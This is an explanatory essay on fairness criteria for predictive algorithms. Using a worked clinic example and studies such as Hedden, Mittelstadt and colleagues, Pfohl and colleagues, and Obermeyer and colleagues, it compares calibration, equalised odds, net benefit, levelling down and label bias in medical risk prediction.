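| Wrong predictions overall | 20% (4 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

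The algorithm does worse in room B because all the coins there are close to fair and so are hard to predict. Hedden tests eleven criteria, including demographic parity and both halves of equalised odds, and the algorithm satisfies only one, calibration within groups. Since the algorithm treats nobody worse because of their room, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

The case leaves open whether calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden supports the requirement with a separate argument. If a score of 0.6 indicated different risks in two groups, a person's group would change what their score is evidence for, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

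His conclusion is about predictions, not the decisions people base on them. He accepts that a fair prediction can have bad effects in an unjust society, and that developers should sometimes alter a fair algorithm to prevent them. Where possible, though, he would leave the algorithm unchanged and address those effects through other policies. For example, a city can offset the burden of a congestion charge on poor drivers by cutting their income tax instead of changing the charge.

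### Whose chance is 40%?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equality of false positive rates does not track fairness at all. In one of his examples, a teacher marks papers from different sections of a course by the same standard, yet the sections can still have different rates of mistaken grades. A student has no reason to prefer the section with the lower rate, because the same paper would get the same grade in either.

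The argument undermines the inference from a group's error rate to an individual's chance. Take an ill member of group 2 with a score of 0.1. If she had the same symptoms but belonged to group 1, where the true positive rate is 60% rather than 40%, her score would still be 0.1 and the clinic still would not treat her. Long contrasts such cases with lotteries, where worse odds for a group are worse odds for each member. The clinic's equalised-odds rule does contain such a lottery, so a high scorer in group 1 would have good reason to prefer being in group 2, where treatment is certain.

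A defender can answer that a patient's chance of treatment depends on what we take as given. Before an ill person knows her symptoms or her score, the best estimate of her chance of treatment is 60% if she belongs to group 1 and 40% if she belongs to group 2. Anyone choosing a group with only this information would choose group 1. This reply has some force, but on its own it applies equally to the patient's age band, blood group and postcode. Each of these groups has its own error rate, and the clinic could not equalise them all, so the defender needs a reason to single out the protected attribute.

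The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about faring worse than others, from non-comparative ones. If the clinic carelessly misses an ill patient, she has a complaint whatever happens to anyone else. Long's argument does not refute that complaint, which is equally strong for the 80 ill people the clinic misses in group 1 and the 90 in group 2.

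### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) presents a summary of a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They point out that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas most predictive models judge a person from data about other, similar people. A patient's score of 0.6 summarises what happened to earlier patients with similar records. Who those patients were, and which of their features were recorded, can vary between groups. Hertweck and her colleagues therefore hold that a fairness criterion might be unnecessary for coins but necessary for predictions of this kind.

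Hedden anticipated part of this. He grants that his rooms are not socially constructed, have no history of oppression and do not influence how the coins land. He also grants that real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar spreads of risk than his rooms. But he replies that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. He adds a version without coins, in which people are divided at random between two rooms and a calibrated algorithm predicts their behaviour. This can be any calibrated algorithm, even one whose inputs reflect an unjust society. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody suffers unfairness because of their room.

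Hedden's argument works against the claim that error rates must be equal for all groups whatsoever. Defenders can instead make a narrower claim about race, sex and similar groups, to which randomly filled rooms are not a counterexample. But the narrower claim needs its own argument. If the wrong lies in the history that gave one group less informative records, then that history makes the prediction objectionable, and unequal error rates are a symptom of it.

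### Error rates as evidence

Hellman's position is close to this. She thinks error rates matter more than predictive accuracy for fair action, but she treats a gap in them as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Criminal law treats a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal, following the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In civil cases the two errors count about equally, so the standard of proof is lower. An algorithm that leaned towards false positives for one group and false negatives for another might seem to apply different standards to them.

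The clinic's ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, in group 1 and 4.7/60, or 0.08, in group 2, which means its errors in group 2 lean more towards missed illness. The clinic weighs the errors 7 to 3 in both groups, so the difference in ratios here comes from the spread of risk. An auditor therefore cannot infer the standard from the ratio alone. Hedden's rooms, with ratios of 3 and 1, are another example.

Hellman acknowledges that the measure can mislead, but says it may reveal two problems. The data may be biased, as when police arrest reckless young men for drunk driving but escort reckless young women home. The algorithm may also compound an earlier injustice. Hedden agrees that violations of the criteria he rejects can be some evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

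A gap in error rates is stronger evidence of unfairness when a fair model would rarely produce a similar gap. When base rates differ, nearly every fair model produces some gap, so a small one is weak evidence. A large gap between groups with similar base rates is more suspicious, because it is less likely to be explained by an innocent difference in how risk is spread within each group.

### Calibration under the same scrutiny

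Calibration also has critics. Hellman gives the example of a professor whose exam is three-quarters multiple choice and measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Before deciding whether the exam is unfair to men, Hellman wants to know whether it gives them grades that are too low, too high or simply less reliable.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose that 75% of women and 70% of men with "excellent" interview ratings go on to succeed. Few would conclude from this alone that the interviewers had wronged anyone. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude that violating calibration between groups is discriminatory in some uses of a prediction and unobjectionable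 in others.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva suggests a new criterion, "base rate tracking", which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. The clinic's scores pass, with averages of 0.20 and 0.15 and base rates of 20% and 15%, and so does Hedden's algorithm, with an average of 0.5 in each room. Every calibrated score passes. But a score would also pass if it gave each group the right average while assigning the high scores to the wrong people, so the criterion can detect only a bias against a group as a whole.

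Fabian Beigang would keep the familiar criteria but apply them after matching the groups on features relevant to the outcome. Suppose we keep 80 of group 1's high scorers and 720 of its low scorers, so that a tenth are high scorers, as in group 2. Group 1's true positive rate then falls to 40% (48 of 120), equal to group 2's. Matching removes the effect of infra-marginality, and the resulting criterion is close to Corbett-Davies and Goel's principle of treating equal risks equally. Someone must also decide which features are relevant, and those features might themselves reflect injustice.

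In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning can hold together with equalised odds even when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. But this compatibility is no reason to think fairness requires either condition.

### When nobody knows the true risk

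Infra-marginality applies unchanged to medicine, as the diabetes data show. The distribution of risk differs between groups, so a gap in error rates does not by itself mean that a clinic has applied a harsher standard to one of them.

It is harder to show that a clinic treats equal risks equally. Hedden's coins are labeled with their true chances, but a clinic can only estimate a patient's risk from the features it has measured. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that an inaccurate classifier must depart to some extent from a single threshold on true risk, and that higher accuracy brings it closer. A clinic that applies one threshold to poor estimates may therefore treat patients with the same true risk differently.

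When Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues left race out of their diabetes model, it underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then worked like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Checking calibration by group would reveal this error.

Such a check would not show whether the clinic had measured the right things. Risk always depends on the information used to estimate it. In group 2, the clinic's score was calibrated before and after the blood test that refined it, and the threshold was 0.3 throughout. A defender of the old score could correctly say that the clinic had treated equal estimated risks equally, even though it had left untreated 30 ill people whom a better test would have found.

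Long's argument also weakens when a measurement works differently across groups, because Long assumes that a patient would have the same score if she belonged to the other group. Skin colour affects pulse oximeters, so two patients with the same oxygen level can get different readings and different scores. The one with the misleading reading has reason to wish she belonged to the other group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a model can correct for such differences if it includes group membership and the labels are accurate. The correction restores the right average risk for each reading, but if the device is also less precise in one group, the model cannot recover the lost precision.

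Whether group 2 has a complaint then depends on why its scores were less informative. If no better test existed, the clinic did what it could. If researchers had developed the original measurements mainly on group 1 and nobody checked how well they worked in group 2, members of group 2 could fairly object. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about this kind of failure, noting that inexperienced designers can produce discriminatory effects by leaving important predictors out of a model.

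Comparing the AUC by group helps detect the problem, because the AUC adjusts for differences in base rates, though imperfectly. In group 2, the blood test raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.76, close to group 1's 0.75, so the score now separates ill patients from healthy patients about equally well in both groups. The false positive rates still differ, but that gap reflects the difference in base rates.

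## What equal error rates cost patients

The blood test raised group 2's true positive rate without taking treatment from anyone, but somebody has to decide that such a test is worth paying for. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion gives decision makers a reason to pay. Suppose a lender predicts repayment poorly in a small group. If it only wants to maximise profit, it may refuse most of the group, including reliable borrowers, rather than spend money on telling them apart. Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept as large a share of reliable borrowers in this group as in any other. Until it can identify them, it must also lend to more people who will default, and it loses money on those loans. This moves the "burden of uncertainty" to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data.

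Equalised odds creates a stronger incentive because the worst-predicted group sets the limit for all the others, so even a very small group can reduce profits across the whole business.

The argument suits lending because bad loans cost the lender money. In a clinic, both kinds of error harm patients, and the clinic faces consequences only if its staff, a regulator or an insurer imposes them. A hospital that earns a fee for each treatment could even profit if it equalised its error rates by treating more low-risk people.

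Companies can also shift the burden of reducing disparities onto others. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement to reduce disparities in who sees ads. The system reduced the disparities that the settlement measured. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities, and the settlement's measures did not prevent this.

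### Net benefit in the clinic

Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. It counts the ill patients whom a clinic treats and subtracts the well patients whom it treats, weighted by the odds of the treatment threshold T:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × T / (1 − T).

At the clinic's threshold of 0.3, the odds are 3/7. The clinic now treats 180 ill patients and 120 well ones, which gives a net benefit of 180 − 120 × 3/7 = 128.6. This is as good as treating about 129 ill patients and no well ones.

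The table compares this with three ways of equalising error rates, using the score the clinic already has. Figures are rounded.

| Rule | Ill patients treated (of 350) | Well patients treated (of 1,650) | Net benefit in group 1 | Net benefit in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 180 | 120 | 85.7 | 42.9 | 128.6 |
| Equal opportunity, lowering group 1 to 40% | 140 | 93 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 100.0 |
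| Equalised odds | 145 | 114 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 96.1 |
| Equal opportunity, raising group 2 to 60% | 210 | 390 | 85.7 | −42.9 | 42.9 |

If the clinic lowers group 1's true positive rate to 40%, 40 ill people lose their treatment and nobody in group 2 gains anything. About 27 well members of group 1 avoid unnecessary treatment, but the clinic cannot tell who they are. Each patient it turns away has a 60% chance of being ill, twice the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

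Equalised odds leaves both groups worse off. In group 2, the clinic treats two more ill people than before, but also 19 more well people. Group 2's low true positive rate was the reason for the adjustment, yet the group's net benefit falls from 42.9 to 36.9.

Raising group 2 to 60% reaches more ill people than the other options but has the lowest net benefit. The clinic must treat another 300 low scorers, of whom only 30 are ill. Group 2's net benefit becomes negative, so its members would do better on average if the clinic treated none of them. The comparison with lending fails here. Most of the extra people a lender accepts from a badly predicted group want the loan, and the lender takes the risk, but nine out of ten of the extra patients the clinic treats suffer a needless treatment.

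### Why the cheapest adjustment lowers group 1

Equal opportunity leaves the common true positive rate open, so an optimiser picks the one with the highest net benefit.

Suppose both groups are at 40% and the clinic considers raising both by one percentage point. In group 1 it can add high scorers, so it treats 2 more ill people and 1.3 more well ones, which raises net benefit by 1.4. In group 2 it has already treated every high scorer, so to treat another 1.5 ill people it must also treat 13.5 well ones, which lowers net benefit by 4.3. Each extra point therefore lowers the total by 2.9, and the optimiser stays at 40%.

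If group 1 had more than 3,000 members rather than 1,000, with the same mix of scores, its gain from each extra point would exceed group 2's loss, and the optimiser would instead raise group 2 to 60%. It would do the same with equal-sized groups if the treatment threshold were between 10% and about 19%, because a needless treatment would then count for less. Below 10%, the clinic would treat everyone anyway.

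*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why optimisers often make performance worse for the better-off group. A developer usually looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity criterion. Accuracy falls least when the model's least confident predictions are changed, and both groups contain some of these. Changing them slightly improves performance for the worse-off group and reduces it for the better-off group. If the developer closed the gap only by improving performance for the worse-off group, they would have to change predictions the model is more confident about and lose more accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a calibrated score, adjusting both groups is optimal.

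They also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on census data about income and on German credit records. With Fairlearn, they equalised the share of positive decisions, the true positive rate and the true negative rate in turn. Each time, the software raised the lower group's rate and reduced the higher group's. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 did the same. Developers can easily overlook this because fairness reports usually give the gap between groups but not each group's rate.

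### What better data are worth

The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe does appear in the clinic's figures. With the blood test and no constraint, the clinic treats 210 ill patients and 140 well ones, for a net benefit of 150.0, which is 21.4 more than without the test. Under equal opportunity, the test raises net benefit from 100.0 to 150.0, a gain of 50.0. Under equalised odds, it raises net benefit from 96.1 to 139.3, a gain of 43.2. Either criterion therefore at least doubles the clinic's incentive to buy the test, provided that the people who control its budget care about net benefit.

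The test adds more benefit under equal opportunity because 28.6 of the 50.0 gain restores benefit that patients had before the clinic adopted the criterion. Patients go without that benefit until the test is available, or permanently if nobody can develop or afford one.

The calculation also supports the claim that equalised odds gives small groups more weight. If group 2 had 100 members instead of 1,000, equal opportunity would reduce net benefit by 8.6, all of it in group 2, because treating more of that group's low scorers would produce the smallest loss. Equalised odds would reduce net benefit by 27.2, of which 26.6 would fall on group 1. The stronger incentive under equalised odds comes from a larger loss to patients who have no say in what data the clinic collects.

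A health service could reward better prediction more directly, for instance by making part of a developer's payment depend on improving the model for the group it serves worst. This would put the cost of poor prediction on someone who can improve the model, as Hardt and colleagues intended, without withdrawing treatment from anyone in the meantime.

### Equalising predictions in hospital records

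The clinic's score is invented and unusually coarse. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) tested how parity criteria affect models trained on three large sets of American health records.

| Records | Patients | Outcomes | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of at least seven days; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
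| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of at least seven days; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 26,170 | Intensive care for more than three days; for more than seven days; death in intensive care; death in hospital | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

Counting each outcome with each attribute gives 25 combinations. For each one, the researchers trained neural networks to minimise

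prediction error + λ × violation of the criterion,

where a larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy for the sake of parity. The criterion was demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. For each criterion, one penalty compared the groups' whole distributions of scores and another compared only their averages. The researchers tried all six penalties at ten strengths, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 10.

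Even without a penalty, the models worked much better for some groups than for others. The model that predicted readmission at Stanford had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.78 for Asian patients and 0.80 for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Yet in every group its average prediction was within one percentage point of the observed rate, which was about 5% overall. A developer who checked only calibration would have seen little sign of how poorly the model ranked Black patients.

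With few exceptions, the more strongly Pfohl and colleagues penalised violations of equalised odds or equal opportunity, the worse the models performed in every group, including the groups that already had the poorest predictions. Calibration within groups generally deteriorated as well. Sometimes the penalty increased the disparity it was meant to reduce. When they tried to equalise readmission scores between men and women who were readmitted, the strongest penalty raised their measure of the disparity from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

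Penalising violations of demographic parity had more varied effects. In the readmission model, one such penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but the evidence for that gain is weak because it comes from only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. The Stanford data contain 7,813 Black patients, 5.8% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, and the researchers tested their models on a tenth of all patients.

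Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exaggerate the losses. It penalizes disparity in general, whereas some newer methods limit disparity and then search for the best model within that limit, which might sacrifice less. Their finding is strong evidence about penalties during training but weaker evidence about post-processing, which can leave the underlying score intact.

### Statins and treatment guidelines

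A lower AUC harms patients only if it leads to worse decisions. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) narrowed the differences in error rates between groups in a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes, but left open whether this would serve patients' long-term interests. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues addressed that question in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022) by calculating the net benefit of prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol.

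American guidelines use a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to decide when to consider statins. Intermediate risk starts at 7.5% and high risk at 20%. The researchers assumed that statins reduce any patient's risk by 27.5% of its original value, which is 2.1 percentage points for a patient at 7.5% and 5.5 points for a patient at 20%. If 7.5% is the right threshold, a reduction of 2.1 points is just enough to justify the drug's side effects and burden.

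The training data were insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Without a fairness penalty, true and false positive rates were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common the disease was in each group. A penalty for violating equalised odds brought the rates together. A very strong penalty also moved everyone's score towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. The scores therefore no longer matched the guidelines' thresholds.

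Strong penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, at both thresholds. Weak penalties made little difference and slightly improved calibration, because the original model had overestimated risk. Most of the loss under strong penalties came from wrong risk estimates, while the AUC fell only modestly. Pfohl and colleagues could therefore recover most of the lost benefit by adjusting the thresholds for these errors. But the groups' error rates then differed about as much as they had without a penalty, or more. After this adjustment, no model trained for equalised odds had a higher net benefit in any group than the ordinary model.

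These results assume that the records capture disease equally well in every group, that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold, and that statins give everyone the same proportional benefit. Net benefit also does not measure how much a group loses from the lack of a better score.

### The levelling-down objection

Political philosophers have long debated cases where equality makes some people worse off and nobody better off. If equality is valuable in itself, then destroying a benefit that only some people enjoy improves things in at least one respect. Critics object that a change cannot be an improvement if it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an extreme example in which a lifeboat will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard, and someone who cared only about equal welfare would prefer that all three drown.

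Most egalitarians value people's welfare as well as equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that machine learning developers have nevertheless defaulted to valuing equality alone, because they measure the gap between groups and ignore how well each group does.

Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can first flag more Black patients about whom the model is unsure. This finds more cancers but requires more scans, and the developer stops when further false alarms would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by removing flags from white patients, which leaves more of them with undiagnosed cancer and does not help any Black patient.

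Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" only for losses that aren't needed to help the other group. Lowering group 1 to 40% is a clear case. They also cite a worse result from Zietlow and colleagues' analysis of fairness methods in computer vision, where most of the methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

They add that levelling down can insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents gained formal equality but had no public pool to use. The comparison with software is imperfect because the city's decision expressed hostility, whereas an optimiser has no attitude to anyone. Still, patients in group 2 who asked for better diagnosis could reasonably feel dismissed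 if the clinic responded by treating fewer people in group 1.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to choosing a model because its error rates differ little between groups. They do not object to measuring error rates, and they consider a gap a useful warning that a system may be harming one group.

### Minimum standards and the worst-off group

As an alternative to equality, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints". A developer might require a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group. Lowering the rate in a group that is already above 70% does not help meet this requirement, so the constraint does not lead an optimiser to do it.

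A minimum prevents levelling down, but it can still do harm. If our clinic required at least 50% in each group, group 1 would keep its 60%. To raise group 2 from 40%, the clinic would treat another 150 low scorers, of whom 15 are ill, and group 2's net benefit would fall from 42.9 to zero. Meeting a minimum this way lowers net benefit for any calibrated score whose threshold reflects patients' interests, because everyone the clinic adds has a risk below the level at which treatment is worthwhile. In such cases, a minimum works better as a condition for approving the model. If the model cannot meet it at a sensible threshold, the developer has to find better predictors.

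In medical imaging, false alarms often matter much less than missed disease, so minimum detection rates for each group are easier to defend than equal ones. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, consider such minimums more relevant to clinical practice than equal opportunity, which a useless model can satisfy by giving every patient the same answer. They also address the problem that developers must hold back some images from training to check the error rates, which makes the model worse, especially for groups with few images.

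Rystrøm and colleagues address this by training several classifiers on different parts of the data, so that together they use all of it. The developer adjusts each classifier to reach the minimum detection rate on images not used to train it, and the classifiers then decide by majority vote. Voting also improves detection if each classifier detects more than half of the ill patients and their errors are independent. Three such classifiers that each detect 70% will together detect 78%. If each detects only 40%, the vote detects 35%, so voting can reduce detection when the minimum is below one half. Real classifiers trained on similar images make many of the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. On three medical imaging datasets, the method nevertheless achieved better combinations of fairness and accuracy than existing methods.

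They also calculate how far above the minimum a developer should aim. To be confident that the true positive rate will be at least k among n future ill patients, a developer who checks the model on m ill patients needs a rate there of

k + z × √(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the clinic wanted to guarantee 60% for the next 150 ill members of group 2 and had 150 others to check, it would need 69% among those others. Small groups need a larger margin, and reaching it usually means more false alarms.

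Minimax fairness means choosing the model that performs best for whichever group fares worst, without setting a fixed minimum. One way to train such a model is to check the groups repeatedly and give more weight to patients from the group with the worst results. The model may perform worse for the better-off group, but only where this helps the worst-off group.

In the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues measured how this method affected AUC and net benefit. The method did not increase the AUC for any group and usually reduced it. Giving a group more weight in training cannot add information that is missing from its records. One version slightly increased net benefit for some groups, but only because its risk estimates happened to be more accurate near the treatment threshold. The advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected the thresholds of all the models.

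The result of a minimax rule also depends on the measure used. If the clinic minimised the highest rate of missed illness, it would treat all 2,000 patients, for a net benefit of −357. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes instead measuring the net benefit in each group, before and after a model is introduced, and raising the lowest. If treatment is available to everyone who needs it, raising the lowest net benefit doesn't conflict with the interests of the whole population. The clinic can use whichever model is best for each group, and its present rule already gives group 2 the highest net benefit that the existing score allows.

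Comparing the groups' net benefits directly can be misleading because fewer members of group 2 are ill. A perfect test would have a net benefit of 200 in group 1 but only 150 in group 2. The clinic now achieves 43% of the maximum net benefit in group 1 and 29% in group 2, so group 2 does worse even after allowing for the difference in illness rates.

### When a loss may be a fair price

Some people accept the losses. Kuppler and colleagues, whose paper Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, favour equal error rates because they see no obvious reason why anyone should deserve or need a higher chance of error than others. In medicine, defenders of this view have to explain why a patient in group 1 should go undiagnosed when diagnosing her would take nothing from anyone else.

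A better defence is that a temporary loss can force a lasting improvement. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to any couple until the dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly withhold good performance from a profitable majority until a company improves its model for everyone else. This tactic deliberately uses the incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe. It is much easier to justify when it delays a wedding than when it delays a cancer diagnosis, and it requires a realistic prospect that the company will respond.

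Narrowing a gap in error rates can also have little effect on overall performance. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested bias mitigation on diagnostic models that read computer-reconstructed images. On chest X-rays, mitigation tended to reduce the gap in true positive rates slightly, and performance remained mostly stable. Performance fell more on a set of brain tumour scans. The chest X-ray results are consistent with the statin results, where weak penalties did almost no harm but strong ones did more. Stable average performance could conceal a loss in one group, so developers should report each group's true positive rate before and after mitigation.

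When treatment is scarce, equalizing true positive rates can leave the total number of ill people treated unchanged. Suppose the clinic has only 200 places for its 300 high scorers. If it allocates them by lottery, each high scorer has a two-thirds chance of treatment, and the true positive rate is 40% in group 1 and 27% in group 2. If it instead gives 114 places to group 1 and 86 to group 2, the rate is 34% in both. Either way, the clinic expects to treat 120 ill people and 80 well ones, because all the high scorers have the same risk. Group 1 loses about 11 needed treatments and group 2 gains the same number. This redistributes treatment rather than levelling down, but it requires the clinic to give patients with the same risk different chances of treatment depending on their group.

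The clinic could also give 100 places to each group. Both would then have a net benefit of 42.9, but the true positive rate would be 30% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Equal opportunity and equal net benefit therefore require different allocations of the same 200 places. With a finer score, either policy would usually pass over some higher-risk patients for lower-risk ones, and the total benefit would fall. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* recommends plotting the thresholds for which no alternative improves both the total benefit and the lowest group's benefit, so that decision-makers can see how much of one they would give up for the other.

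## When the recorded outcome is not the patient's need

The clinic's figures assume that a definitive test correctly shows who was ill. Few health records are that reliable. A record may show what an insurer paid, what a doctor happened to diagnose, or whether a patient died after a particular treatment. Equalised odds compares predictions with whatever label the developer supplies, so a model that reproduced the label exactly would satisfy the criterion even if the label were wrong.

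Hardt and colleagues anticipated the problem, and the first advice in their conclusions is to choose a reliable target variable. They also argue that all supervised learning needs reliable outcomes, and that its broad success shows many applications have them. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can accurately predict a recorded outcome that doesn't reflect the patient's need.

A label can misstate a patient's need because it measures something else, such as cost. It can also misstate need when doctors never diagnosed the illness or when treatment changed the outcome before anyone recorded it.

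### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans each year.

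The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm calculated scores from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the current year.

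Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately therefore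 had to understate Black patients' illness.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the predictions covered, so it shows how large the gap was. A real algorithm would not have that information and could not be expected to close the gap completely.

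### Which parity tests the algorithm would have passed

The verdict on this algorithm depends on the label as much as on the criterion.

| Test | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Cost | Approximately passed |
| Calibration within groups | Health | Failed |
| Equal opportunity | High cost | Probably failed, in Black patients' favour |
| Equal opportunity | Poor health | Very probably failed, against Black patients |
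| Demographic parity | None needed | Failed, in Black patients' favour |

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, and the other results follow from their figures with varying certainty. Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, so they would tend to have lower scores and a smaller chance of selection. This violates equal opportunity if the label is poor health. If the label is high cost, the score resembles the clinic's score, which is calibrated but has a higher true positive rate in the group with more high scorers.

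Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records but 17.7% of automatic selections, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients' records and 2.8% of White patients' records. An auditor who checked only demographic parity might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Enforcing parity would have reduced their share of places to 11.9%, even though they had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

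### Illness that nobody diagnoses

Suppose our clinic can afford the definitive test only for the patients it flags. It learns about other ill patients only if a doctor later diagnoses them. In group 1, doctors eventually diagnose all 80 ill patients the clinic missed. Members of group 2 see doctors less often, so doctors eventually diagnose only 30 of the 90 ill patients the clinic missed in that group.

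| | Group 1 | Group 2, in fact | Group 2, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 150 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Illness among patients who score 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The clinic still finds 60 ill members of group 2, but the audit divides this number by 90 instead of 150. This makes the clinic appear to serve group 2 better than group 1, when the opposite is true. The AUC is falsely reassuring too. A calibration check does show a discrepancy, but it leads to the wrong correction, because the score of 0.1 now appears to overestimate risk in group 2.

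In general, if the true positive rate is s and doctors eventually diagnose a share d of the ill patients whom the clinic misses, then

recorded true positive rate = s / (s + d(1 − s)).

For group 2, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If doctors diagnosed none of the missed patients, the recorded rate would be 100%, however many the clinic missed. If d were the same in both groups, the recorded rates would be too high but would still rank the groups correctly, so the ranking can reverse only when doctors miss illness more often in one group.

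Enforcing equal opportunity on these records would make things worse for group 2. The easiest way to equalise the recorded rates is to lower group 2's from 67% to 60% by withdrawing treatment from 10 of its 100 high scorers. Six of those 10 are ill. Group 2's actual true positive rate would fall from 40% to 36%, while group 1's would stay at 60%.

A better model would not solve the problem if developers trained it on the same records. In the audit, a model that predicted recorded illness perfectly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. But it would find all 200 ill people in group 1 and only 90 of the 150 in group 2.

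Paulus and Kent describe how such errors can sustain themselves. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder there. A model trained on recorded diagnoses could therefore direct more screening to people who already get plenty of it. The extra screening would find more cancers, and the next model would learn from those records.

### Outcomes that treatment has changed

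Even a complete and accurate record can mislead when care affects what happens to patients. Paulus and Kent give the example of models that predict death in intensive care, which doctors may use to decide that further treatment is futile. If some hospitals treat less aggressively or provide worse care, more of their patients die. A model trained on data from many hospitals may then assign a higher risk of death to the types of patients those hospitals serve, and doctors may withdraw treatment from those patients earlier.

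Suppose 40% of patients with some condition would die despite full treatment. At one hospital, doctors withdraw treatment early from 20% of patients with the condition, all of whom die. The recorded death rate is 20% plus 40% of the remaining 80%, or 52%. A model trained there gives such patients a score of 0.52. If doctors then take any score above 0.5 to mean that treatment is futile, they withdraw it from all patients with the condition, and they all die.

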